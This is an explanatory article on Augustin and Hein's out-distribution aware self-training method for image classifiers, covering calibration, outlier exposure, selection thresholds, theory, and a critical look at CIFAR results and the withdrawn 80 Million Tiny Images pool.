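# Out-distribution aware self-training: Augustin and Hein's method for learning from mostly irrelevant images

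## What problem does the paper try to solve?

Out-distribution aware self-training (ODST) trains an image classifier on a modest set of labeled pictures plus about 79 million unlabeled ones, most of which show nothing the classifier should learn to recognize. In *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, Augustin and Hein (2020) report that three rounds of ODST cut a standard network's error from 3.19% to 1.88% on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of small photographs. With ordinary self-training, they found that the network improved for one round and then got worse.

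Maximilian Augustin and Matthias Hein wrote the paper while at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where Hein leads a research group. Augustin left the group in 2025 and, according to the university, is now at the company Mistral AI.

Augustin and Hein start from the problem that a person has to label each training image, whereas unlabeled images are available by the million. Semi-supervised learning trains on both kinds at once, and it works under the right conditions. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and got an error of 20.26%. When they added about 41,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, the best method they tried reduced the error to 13.13%.

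Those extra images all came from the same ten classes, because the experimenters had taken a fully labeled dataset and removed most of the labels. This setting, in which every unlabeled image belongs to a known class, is called the closed world. Images gathered from the web may not belong to any known class. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a classifier for ten particular faces whose unlabeled data is a large collection of random people's faces, almost none of which will belong to the ten. Augustin and Hein chose the open world, in which much of the unlabeled data belongs to no known class.

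### Probabilities, confidence and calibration

A neural network that sorts images into K classes computes K scores for an image x, one per class, written f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat p_s(x) = \frac{\exp f_s(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest of them, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. Since the probabilities always add up to one, the classifier cannot output "none of these". The closest it can come is to give every class the same probability, which makes its confidence 1/K, the lowest possible value.

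Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which compares a label p with the prediction:

$$L(p,\hat p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \hat p_i$$

A label from a person puts all its weight on one class, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is right and 2.41 if the third is. The formula also works with soft labels, which spread their weight over several classes. The loss is then smallest when the prediction matches the label, so training on a label with equal weight on all classes pushes the confidence towards 1/K.

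A classifier is well calibrated if, among the images on which its confidence is 80%, it gets about 80% right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had become worse even as networks made fewer errors. It recommended a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant before applying the softmax. This changes the network's confidence without changing which class comes first. But calibration in this sense only concerns images from the known classes, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on horses and trucks and still be badly overconfident about a picture that is neither, which is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

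### The self-training loop

Self-training is one of the older forms of semi-supervised learning. Augustin and Hein describe it as a loop:

1. Train a model, the teacher, on the labeled images.
2. Let the teacher label every image in the unlabeled pool. These are pseudo-labels.
3. Select some of the pool, for instance the images on which the teacher is most confident.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the labeled images and the selected ones together.
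5. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

The student's training loss has a term for each source of data. If n is the number of labeled images and I the selected set, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\hat p_{\text{student}}(x_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|I|}\sum_{z\in I} L\big(\hat p_{\text{teacher}}(z),\hat p_{\text{student}}(z)\big)$$

where λ sets how much the pseudo-labeled images count. Nothing in the second term checks the teacher's answers. If the teacher takes a truck for a car and is confident about it, the student trains on that truck as a car, and may then make the same mistake on similar trucks with more confidence than before. Wrong labels pass down the line in this way even in a closed world.

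An open world also contains images that have no right label. Suppose a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles is given a portrait of a woman with long brown hair. It has to divide its probability among ten classes, none of which fits, and the hair and long face might lead it to put 93% on "horse". If the selection rule accepts anything above 90%, the portrait goes into the training set as a horse. The student trained on that set learns a slightly wrong version of the horse class and accepts more portraits in the next round.

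Something very close to this happened in the paper's own experiments. In the later rounds of ordinary self-training, Augustin and Hein found human faces labelled "dog", portraits labelled "horse" and flags labelled "plane". The usual test can fail to reveal this fault, because a test set containing only the ten classes has no portraits. Accuracy on real horses may hold steady or even improve while the classifier becomes more and more confident that people are horses. Augustin and Hein consider this a safety problem as well as a loss of accuracy.

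How much this matters depends on what is in the pool. Augustin and Hein use 80 Million Tiny Images, which its makers collected by running web searches for more than 53,000 nouns. CIFAR-10 is a small labeled extract from this collection, so the pool contains more horses and trucks, but Augustin and Hein put the ratio at roughly 100 unrelated images for each one from the ten classes. At that ratio, fewer than 800,000 of the 79 million images belong to the ten classes. A selection rule that kept all of those and wrongly admitted only one unrelated image in a hundred would still admit about 780,000 unrelated images, making half of the new training data wrong.

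### Evidence that unrelated images do harm

Oliver and colleagues showed in 2018 that adding unlabeled images from the wrong classes could leave a classifier worse off than using no unlabeled images at all. Their classifier had to learn the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 from 400 labeled images of each. The unlabeled images came from four classes, and the experiment varied how many of those four were among the six animals. *Fix-A-Step* (2022), which reused the design, lists the unlabeled classes as airplanes, dogs, frogs and horses at 25% mismatch, and airplanes, cars, ships and trucks at 100%. Oliver and colleagues had not re-tuned the methods for this experiment, and noted that doing so might narrow the gap. Banitalebi-Dehkordi, Gujjar and Zhang give a starker case in *AuxMix* (2022). FixMatch, a popular method that relies on confident pseudo-labels, reaches 95.7% accuracy with 4,000 labeled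 CIFAR-10 images and the other 46,000 as its unlabeled set. When 100,000 images from another collection, Tiny ImageNet, replace those 46,000, its accuracy falls to 58.48%.

He, Dong and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to experiments of this type in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*. If the unlabeled set has a fixed size, each unrelated image added replaces a relevant one, so a rise in error may come from losing relevant images and have little to do with the unrelated ones. The 2018 experiments used a fixed size, which makes the slope of their error curves hard to interpret. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with training on labeled images alone, because that baseline had no relevant unlabeled images to lose.

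He and colleagues ran the cleaner test, holding the relevant images constant while they added unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 36.5%. Plain pseudo-labeling, where a network trains on its own confident predictions, fell only from 67.7% to 65.4%, which was still above the 61.7% achieved with labels alone. So unrelated images are not always harmful, and the damage depends a good deal on the method. Researchers are still working on the question. *C-Score* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which out-of-distribution images receive confident pseudo-labels and are treated like any other image in training.

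### Why self-training worked on ImageNet

This seems to conflict with two successes from 2019. Both used self-training on huge uncurated image collections to classify ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million labeled training images.

In *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification*, Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues (2019) had a teacher rank the unlabeled images separately for each class, and took the top 16,000 for each. They trained a student on these images, then fine-tuned it on the real labels to correct some of the teacher's mistakes. With a pool of about 90 million Flickr photographs, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 (a common mid-sized network) from 76.4% to 79.1%. Careful selection improved the results. In a separate test with 8 million images, the teacher's ranking gave 79.2%, while a random choice among images with suitable hashtags gave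 76.8%. Taking far more images per class added wrong labels and lowered accuracy.

Xie, Luong and colleagues introduced the Noisy Student method in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), using a Google collection of 300 million images. A teacher network labeled clean images, and a student network at least as large learned to reproduce those labels from distorted versions, with parts of its own network switched off at random. Xie and colleagues kept images with a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class, for a total of 81 million different images. After three rounds, their largest network reached 88.4% accuracy, a record at the time, against 85.5% without the extra data. They discarded low-confidence images, reasoning that these usually lie outside the known classes. This is a reasonable filter, but it does not remove unrelated images that receive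 high confidence.

Augustin and Hein think ImageNet was the easier case because it has so many classes. A random photograph has a fair chance of showing one of a thousand categories but seldom shows one of ten. The argument is plausible, but they give no count of the relevant images in either ImageNet pool, and Xie and colleagues say that a large fraction of theirs belonged to no ImageNet category. The way the data was gathered may also have helped. Yalniz and colleagues got their best ResNet-50 result, 81.2%, from a billion images with hashtags related to ImageNet's classes, so users of a social network had already done part of the selecting.

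Oliver and colleagues considered using 80 Million Tiny Images as a source of unlabeled images for CIFAR-10 but left it out because so many of its images fall outside the ten classes.

### Overconfidence and a partial cure

Selection by confidence is unreliable with a poor pool because networks can be highly confident about unfamiliar images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, which are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. For almost any input x, as the number α grows, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the scores grow at different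 rates, so the gap between the leading class and the others widens without limit and the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent the effect, because the gap still grows without limit after being divided by a constant.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, so it cannot by itself explain the portrait. The same paper's measurements on images are more relevant. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, 82.5% on smoothed random noise and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar inputs but stayed far above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty.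 A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images.

Hein and colleagues also tried training the network to have low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise and dropped sharply on house numbers, but it barely changed on CIFAR-100, where it was still 76.1%.

Real photographs work better as training images. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) added a second term to the usual loss, which trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on images from a large and varied outside collection. For CIFAR-10 that collection was 80 Million Tiny Images. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen image from the known classes, where 50% is chance. On kinds of OOD images not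 used in training, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

Outlier exposure treats its whole collection of outside images as irrelevant. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets, but other images of horses and trucks remained, and the network was trained to give low-confidence predictions on those too. This does little harm if the goal is only to detect strange inputs. Augustin and Hein wanted to use these relevant images for training, so they took a classifier trained with outlier exposure as their first teacher and used it to find them in the same collection.

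## How does the method learn from relevant images and stay unsure about the rest?

ODST keeps the self-training loop but starts each round by calibrating the teacher, and it has its own rules for selecting and labeling images.

### The first teacher

For the first teacher, Augustin and Hein minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\hat p(x_i)\big) + \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{z\in U} L\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1},\hat p(z)\Big)$$

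where U is the pool and (1/K)**1** is the uniform label, which gives each of the K classes the same probability. This is outlier exposure with the pool as the outside collection. Both sums are averages, so the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images together count as much as the 79 million pool images.

The two terms conflict on a pool image of a horse. Its resemblance to the labeled horses pushes the prediction towards "horse", while its uniform label pushes the confidence down towards 10%. A portrait doesn't resemble any of the labeled images, so only the uniform label affects its prediction. The horse should end up with higher confidence than the portrait, and ODST relies on that difference to find the useful images.

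### Step A: calibration

The first teacher's confidence may rank images well and still be too low to serve as a label. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, had measured the problem in networks trained with outlier exposure. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

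$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 classifiers, the error was 14.1% with outlier exposure and 4.8% for an ordinary network. Augustin and Hein explain that the network with outlier exposure trained on an equal mix of labeled and outside images, so its confidence suits that mix and is too low when every image belongs to a known class.

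ODST corrects this with temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant T. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and a T of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual way to choose T, which is to maximize the likelihood of held-out labels. ODST instead picks the T that gives the smallest ECE on labeled validation images.

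Dividing every score by the same temperature only partly corrects the outlier-exposure network's confidence. Augustin and colleagues tried 500 temperatures, and the best one for this network was 0.10, which multiplies every score by ten. It lowered the calibration error from 14.1% to 6.5%, whereas scaling lowered the ordinary network's error from 4.8% to 0.7%. This is probably because the outlier-exposure network loses more confidence on some images than on others, depending on how many similar images are in the pool. On photographs of house numbers, which are easy to tell from pool images, its calibration error was only 0.5% before any scaling. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves a related result, that temperature scaling performs worse the more the known classes overlap with each other.

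The temperature also applies to pool images. Suppose the teacher gives an image 18% for "horse" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. At T = 0.10, the 18% becomes 99%. The ranking of images changes little, so selection is largely unaffected, but the labels change a lot. ODST's own temperatures may have been milder than the one in this earlier experiment. Even so, calibrating a teacher only on known classes can make its labels overconfident, even if it was trained to be unsure.

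### Steps B and C: labeling and selection

The calibrated teacher labels the whole pool. For each class, ODST then takes the images that the teacher assigned to it with the highest confidence, up to a limit of

$$k = \frac{5N(t+1)}{K}$$

where N is the number of labeled images and t is the teacher's number, starting from 0. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 25,000 images per class in the first round, 50,000 in the second and 75,000 in the third. For CIFAR-100, with 450 labeled training images per class, it rises from 2,250 to 6,750.

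The pool may not contain that many frogs, so every selected image must also pass a threshold. ODST computes two thresholds for each class and applies the higher one.

- The in-distribution threshold guards against confusing known classes with each other. It is the lowest predicted probability for "frog" above which at least a share α of the labeled validation images really are frogs.
- The out-distribution threshold guards against unrelated images. ODST runs the teacher on a validation set that contains none of the known classes and finds the probability for "frog" that a share α of those images do not exceed.

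Augustin and Hein set the required precision α to 99.8% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for CIFAR-100, where the base classifier makes more mistakes. They argue that a required precision is easier to choose and interpret than a raw confidence threshold, such as the 0.3 that Xie and colleagues used. For CIFAR-10, the labeled validation images were CIFAR-10.1, and the unrelated ones were CIFAR-100 without its buses and pickup trucks, which are too similar to CIFAR-10's cars and trucks. For CIFAR-100, they held out 50 labeled images per class and used CIFAR-10 without cars and trucks as the unrelated set.

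The first threshold requires a precision of 99.8%, which leaves room for practically no mistakes. CIFAR-10.1 has about 200 images per class, and one mistake among 200 lowers precision to 99.5%. The most confident error in the validation set therefore determines the threshold.

The second is looser than it sounds because the pool is so large. If 0.2% of unrelated images pass for each class, and about 78 million pool images are unrelated, some 156,000 wrong images could pass for "frog" alone, twice the third-round limit. CIFAR-100 has many images of animals and vehicles, so its images are probably harder to reject than typical pool images, and the true rate should be lower. But the thresholds can't guarantee a clean selection unless the teacher also ranks the real frogs above the false ones. Augustin and Hein acknowledge that the selection can fail if the initial ranking is poor.

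If fewer than k images pass for a class, ODST repeats randomly chosen ones until the class has k. This keeps the classes balanced but can also repeat any mistakes among the images.

### Steps D and E: new labels and a new student

A selected image z keeps the calibrated teacher's probabilities as its soft label, q(z). Every other pool image gets the average of the teacher's prediction and the uniform label:

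$$v(z)=\frac12\Big(\frac1K+\hat p_{\text{teacher}}(z)\Big)$$

Take the portrait that a teacher calls a horse with 93% confidence. If it fails the threshold, its new label gives "horse" (0.93 + 0.10)/2 = 51.5% and each other class about 5.4%. No unselected image can have a label above 1/2 + 1/(2K), which is 55% for ten classes and 50.5% for a hundred. (The paper prints this limit as 1/2 + 1/K, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

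The average is a compromise between a uniform label and the teacher's prediction. A uniform label alone would train the student to be unsure about relevant images that the strict thresholds had left out, and there may be many of those in the early rounds. Using the teacher's prediction unaltered would pass on the teacher's overconfidence. Augustin and Hein tried both alternatives and found the average better overall.

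More recent work on OOD detection supports keeping some class information. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that uniform labels "over-soften" predictions. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, for example, a school bus should stay closer to truck than to cat. They therefore label unrelated images with the network's own predictions, softened by a temperature above 1 that the network learns during training. They measure the percentage of OOD images that pass a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of known images. For CIFAR-10, this rate fell from 19.8% to 17.4% on similar OOD images and from 13.1% to 10.6% on very different ones. For CIFAR-100, it barely changed on similar images (30.7% to 30.1%) but fell from 54.8% to 46.1% on different ones. Their training outliers shared no category with CIFAR, so this benefit can't have come from relevant images hidden among the outliers.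 The result is relevant to Augustin and Hein's second possible reason why soft labels work better, which is that resemblance between classes is useful information.

The student then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n+|I|}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,\hat p(x_i)\big)+\sum_{z\in I}L\big(q(z),\hat p(z)\big)\right]+\frac{1}{|U\setminus I|}\sum_{z\in U\setminus I}L\big(v(z),\hat p(z)\big)$$

where I is the selected set and U∖I the rest of the pool. The first sum trains the student on the labels people gave. The second trains it on the selected images, each with the same weight as a labeled one, and the last keeps it unsure about everything else.

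Giving selected images full weight is risky, as Augustin and Hein acknowledge. With every class at its limit, there are five selected images for each labeled one in the first round and fifteen in the third. Selection errors are also harmful because of how the images are weighted. In the first round, the bracket averages over 300,000 images and the last term over almost 79 million, so moving one image into the selected set multiplies its weight by about 260. Failing to select an image of a horse does little harm by comparison, which is a good argument for strict thresholds.

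### What the theory proves

The first teacher learns from contradictory labels, and Augustin and Hein wanted to show that this doesn't spoil its decisions. They ask what the best possible classifier would predict with unlimited data. Write p_in(x) for the density of known-class images at x, roughly how common images like x are among them, and p_all(x) for the same quantity in the pool. Let p_in(k|x) be the true probability of class k for a known-class image that looks like x. Lemma 3.1 gives the best prediction for the first teacher's loss:

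$$\hat p(k|x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(k|x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac1K\,p_{\text{all}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{all}}(x)}$$

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on two conflicting labels for the same image is equivalent to training on their weighted average. The loss is smallest when the prediction equals that average. Mixing in the uniform label adds the same amount to every class's probability and shrinks the differences between them, so the classes keep their order as long as p_in(x) is above zero.

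The lemma is easier to use with r = p_all(x)/(p_in(x) + p_all(x)), the weight of the uniform label. Lemma 3.2 covers the later rounds, under the simplification that every pool image gets the previous teacher's prediction as its label:

$$\hat p_t(k|x)=p_{\text{in}}(k|x)+r^{\,t+1}\Big(\frac1K-p_{\text{in}}(k|x)\Big)$$

Each round multiplies the distance between the prediction and the true class probability by r. If r is below 1, this distance shrinks to zero over many rounds, and if r is exactly 1, the prediction stays uniform. In the limit, the classifier is as accurate as possible on known classes and completely unsure about everything else.

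With ten classes and a true class probability of 0.9, the confidence after round t is 0.9 − 0.8r^(t+1). If relevant images make up 1% of the pool and nothing else in it looks like them, then for a relevant image x, p_all(x) is a hundredth of p_in(x) and r is about 0.0099. The table compares such an image with a borderline one and an unrelated one. The last column gives the limit if every pool image received ODST's averaged label instead.

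| Image | r | First teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit in Lemma 3.2 | Limit with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly relevant | 0.0099 | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| Borderline | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.317 | 0.900 | 0.245 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

### Where the theory and the method part ways

The borderline row shows a problem with the limit. An r of 0.9 means that images like this are nine times as dense in the pool as among the known classes. If only 1% of the pool is relevant, about one in 900 pool images of this appearance belongs to a known class. Yet under the lemma the confidence still rises to 0.9, as it does wherever p_in(x) is above zero, however small. If known-class images had even a tiny density everywhere, the limiting classifier would be confident about every image.

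ODST's averaged labels prevent this. With them, the confidence in excess of 1/K settles at

$$0.8\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-r/2}$$

which is about 0.145 for the borderline image, for a total of 0.245. The clearly relevant image loses almost nothing. (This calculation isn't in the paper and, like the lemma, leaves out selection and calibration.) So the step that the theory omits does much of the work of keeping the classifier unsure. Augustin and Hein call their result "just an asymptotic result" and say that real networks need the damping because they become overconfident far from the training data.

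Lemma 3.1 has a practical weakness, because the loss gives the labeled images and the pool equal weight even though relevant images are rare in the pool. Suppose only half of the pool images that look like x are relevant. Then r is 0.0196 and the ideal first teacher's confidence is 0.884, almost the same as the 0.892 for an image with no irrelevant images that look like it. High confidence is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a pool image is relevant. Confidence can still rank images, which is another reason for ODST to set its thresholds on validation data instead of relying on the confidence values themselves.

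### What confidence cannot tell apart

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took the analysis further, with Augustin and Hein among the authors. Their Theorem 2 is Lemma 3.1 in another notation. If p(i|x) is the probability that x comes from the known classes, which is 1 − r here, the confidence of an ideal network trained with outlier exposure is

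$$p(i|x)\Big[\max_{y}p(y|x,i)-\frac1K\Big]+\frac1K$$

Here p(y|x,i) is the probability of class y given that image x belongs to a known class. The formula multiplies how likely the image is to be relevant by how clearly it belongs to one class. A network can estimate relevance more directly with an extra "background" class for unrelated images, or with a separate output, called a binary discriminator, that only separates known-class images from others.

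Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all of these with the same network design and schedule. Their main experiments used OpenImages, which has about nine million training photographs, as the unrelated data because the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content. The table gives the average share of OOD images that are also accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, so lower is better.

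| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Confidence after outlier exposure | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| Background class, using only its own probability | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Binary discriminator trained jointly with a classifier | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| The same discriminator multiplied by the classifier's confidence | 16.0% | 33.0% |

Training on unrelated images matters far more than which of these detectors is used. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, the detectors that used such images directly all fell between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary classifier. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure averaged 15.5% (standard deviation 0.3 points) and the discriminator combined with the classifier averaged 16.3% (standard deviation 0.4 points). By this measure, outlier exposure was a reasonable choice for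 ODST's first teacher.

However, outlier exposure is weaker on similar images than the averages suggest. After training with OpenImages, 54% of CIFAR-100 images still passed as CIFAR-10, compared with 26% after training with Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the generally better results with Tiny Images to CIFAR having been drawn from it, and ODST had the same advantage.

The number of labels also matters. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, outlier exposure with OpenImages reached 72.5% accuracy, while the joint classifier and discriminator reached 86.7%. The comparison favors the joint network, because it was also trained on the other 90% of the images, marked as belonging to known classes. But outlier exposure reached only 41.2% with Tiny Images, so ODST's first teacher could be poor if labels are scarce.

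Bitterwolf and colleagues also constructed a case in which confidence cannot distinguish relevant images from unrelated ones. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, and the other has a national design. Half of the coin photographs used for training show the common side, for which the best possible prediction is 1/K for each of the K countries. The unrelated training images are poker chips, and outlier exposure teaches the network to predict 1/K for each country on these too. The common side of a coin and a poker chip therefore get the same confidence, although a binary discriminator or a classifier with a background class could easily separate them.

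In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the general objection that uncertainty-based methods conflate a model being unsure with an input being out-of-distribution, and that outlier exposure doesn't fix this.

Nobody has tested ODST on coins, but because it selects by confidence, it would select none of the photographs of the common side, however many the pool contained. Changing the temperature wouldn't help, since a uniform prediction stays uniform at any T. This would do little harm, because the label these photographs would receive as unselected images is the correct one. A more realistic case for CIFAR-10 is a blurred animal that could equally be a cat or a dog. Even if the image is certainly relevant, the teacher's confidence can't exceed about 0.5, the same value it gives an image that has only a 44% chance of being relevant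 but would clearly be a dog if it were. ODST should therefore favor images that the teacher already classifies confidently, and leave out some of the ambiguous ones from which a student might have learned more.

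## What did the experiments show, and how strong are they?

Augustin and Hein ran three rounds of ODST on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two networks, a standard ResNet-50 and the much larger PyramidNet-272, parts of which are switched off at random during training. They also ran a smaller test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. ResNet-50 students started from scratch in every round. PyramidNet takes much more computation to train, so its students started from the teacher's weights and trained for only 55 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 1,000 for the first model.

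Augustin and Hein compared ODST with two baselines. ST is ordinary self-training. It starts from a classifier trained only on labeled images, selects images from the pool using only the in-distribution threshold, and ignores the rest. ST-OT adds ODST's second threshold, which is meant to exclude unrelated images, but still ignores unselected images. Both baselines calibrate their teachers and use soft labels, so they are a little better than textbook self-training.

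Besides test error, the main measure is OD-AUROC. For CIFAR-10 it is the average over five sets of unrelated images: CIFAR-100, house numbers, classrooms, flowers and food.

### The withdrawn image collection

The pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, which its makers had taken offline about six months before the paper appeared. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) had shown that its categories included ethnic slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with one slur. The makers apologized and asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. They explained, in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), that there were too many images, and they were too small, for people to check reliably by hand.

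Augustin and Hein wrote that they respected this decision but would continue, because ODST aims to keep unrelated offensive images from influencing the classes and because they used none of the collection's labels. Not using the labels addresses the complaint about slurs, but not the request to delete the data or Prabhu and Birhane's objection that nobody in the pictures had consented. Keeping offensive images from influencing the classes depends on the selection working, and in the baselines it failed on pictures of people in particular. Prabhu and Birhane quote the makers' figure that 23% of the images contain people, which is about 18 million. In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues wrote that they still knew of no established replacement for the collection.

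The pool also contained copies of the test images from both CIFAR datasets, which were drawn from it. Training on those copies would make the test results meaningless. Augustin and Hein found that the clean-up by Hendrycks and colleagues had missed some of them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, had used a far stricter rule, removing every image within a pixel distance of about 7.8 from a CIFAR-10 test image. This removed 13.5 million images, almost none of which were real copies. Augustin and Hein removed every image within a distance of 3, but removed those between 3 and 7.8 only if two measures of visual similarity also indicated a copy. This removed 190,000 images and left 79.1 million, among which they found no test images.

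### Results by round

Each cell gives the first teacher's figure and then those for rounds one, two and three.

| Dataset and network | Method | Test error (%) | OD-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ODST | 3.19, 2.15, 2.01, 1.88 | 98.95, 99.20, 99.16, 98.98 |
| | ST-OT | 3.89, 3.18, 3.04, 3.07 | 92.74, 90.35, 84.14, 85.71 |
| | ST | 3.89, 3.14, 3.20, 3.54 | 92.74, 89.39, 83.73, 75.93 |
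| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | ODST | 1.72, 1.41, 1.31, 1.43 | 99.30, 99.43, 99.44, 99.38 |
| | ST-OT | 1.51, 1.87, 1.86, 1.95 | 95.43, 92.51, 91.51, 91.55 |
| | ST | 1.51, 1.76, 2.08, 2.58 | 95.43, 92.49, 90.07, 87.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ODST | 20.02, 15.91, 15.38, 14.86 | 91.76, 93.42, 93.28, 92.49 |
| | ST-OT | 19.31, 17.97, 17.84, 18.76 | 82.91, 81.36, 77.57, 73.74 |
| | ST | 19.31, 17.56, 17.54, 18.40 | 82.91, 81.20, 76.68, 74.83 |
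| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | ODST | 12.40, 11.17, 11.34, 11.71 | 95.16, 94.91, 94.76, 94.45 |
| | ST-OT | 11.93, 12.47, 13.39, 14.51 | 84.93, 80.97, 78.88, 76.55 |
| | ST | 11.93, 12.29, 13.30, 14.74 | 84.93, 80.43, 78.14, 76.96 |

With ResNet-50, ODST is clearly better than ST. On CIFAR-10, it reduced mistakes on the 10,000 test images from 319 to 188. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the error by 5.16 percentage points, while ST lowered it by at most 1.77.

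Normal self-training (ST) improved ResNet-50 for a round or two. The abstract's claim that normal self-training "deteriorates prediction performance" is true only of PyramidNet, as is the claim in the caption to the CIFAR-100 results that neither baseline improves on its base classifier.

All these figures come from single runs, without error bars. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, in a standard CIFAR-10 setup with an average error of about 5.6%, some pairs of runs differed by more than a point because of the random seed alone. More accurate networks seem to vary less. In *AutoAugment* (2018), which introduced the image distortions that Augustin and Hein used in training, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues report an error of 2.6% ± 0.1 over five runs of a comparable network. Compared with that variation, a gain of 1.31 points is too large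 to be luck. But the second and third rounds on CIFAR-10 gained only 0.14 and 0.13 points, or about 14 test images each, so it is much less certain that ODST improved in every round there. The gains on CIFAR-100 were about half a point per round, which is more convincing.

The PyramidNet results are weaker. Augustin and Hein measure a gain of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10, from an error of 1.72% for ODST's first teacher to 1.31% in the second round. But an ordinary PyramidNet trained without unlabeled images had an error of 1.51%, which reduces the gain to 0.20 points, or 20 test images. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) reports 1.46% ± 0.077 for the same type of network, so a difference of 0.20 points between two single runs is suggestive at best.

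The result also depends on which round is reported. The third round had a higher test error, at 1.43%, but did better on the validation set, CIFAR-10.1, where the error fell from 3.50% to 3.00%. Someone choosing by validation error alone would have picked the third round, which classified eight more test images correctly than the ordinary classifier.

Augustin and Hein also claim the best-known results for both networks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, PyramidNet's error of 1.31% beats the previous best of 1.36%, which *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) also reports. The difference is five fewer misclassified test images. On CIFAR-100, the claim is wrong for PyramidNet. ODST's best error was 11.17%, whereas Cubuk and colleagues averaged 10.7% with the same type of network and no extra images. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues reached 10.3% in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving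 Generalization* (2020), two months before ODST appeared. ODST trained on a tenth fewer labeled images, though, because Augustin and Hein held those out for validation.

Two further measures concern images that show the known classes but look different from the training images. The first is CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to the CIFAR-10 test images. ODST lowered ResNet-50's error on it from 16.86% to 14.19% in one round, but the error then rose to 15.46%. ST ended at 19.04%. But with PyramidNet, the ordinary classifier had the lowest error, 12.21%, compared with 12.88% for ODST's best round.

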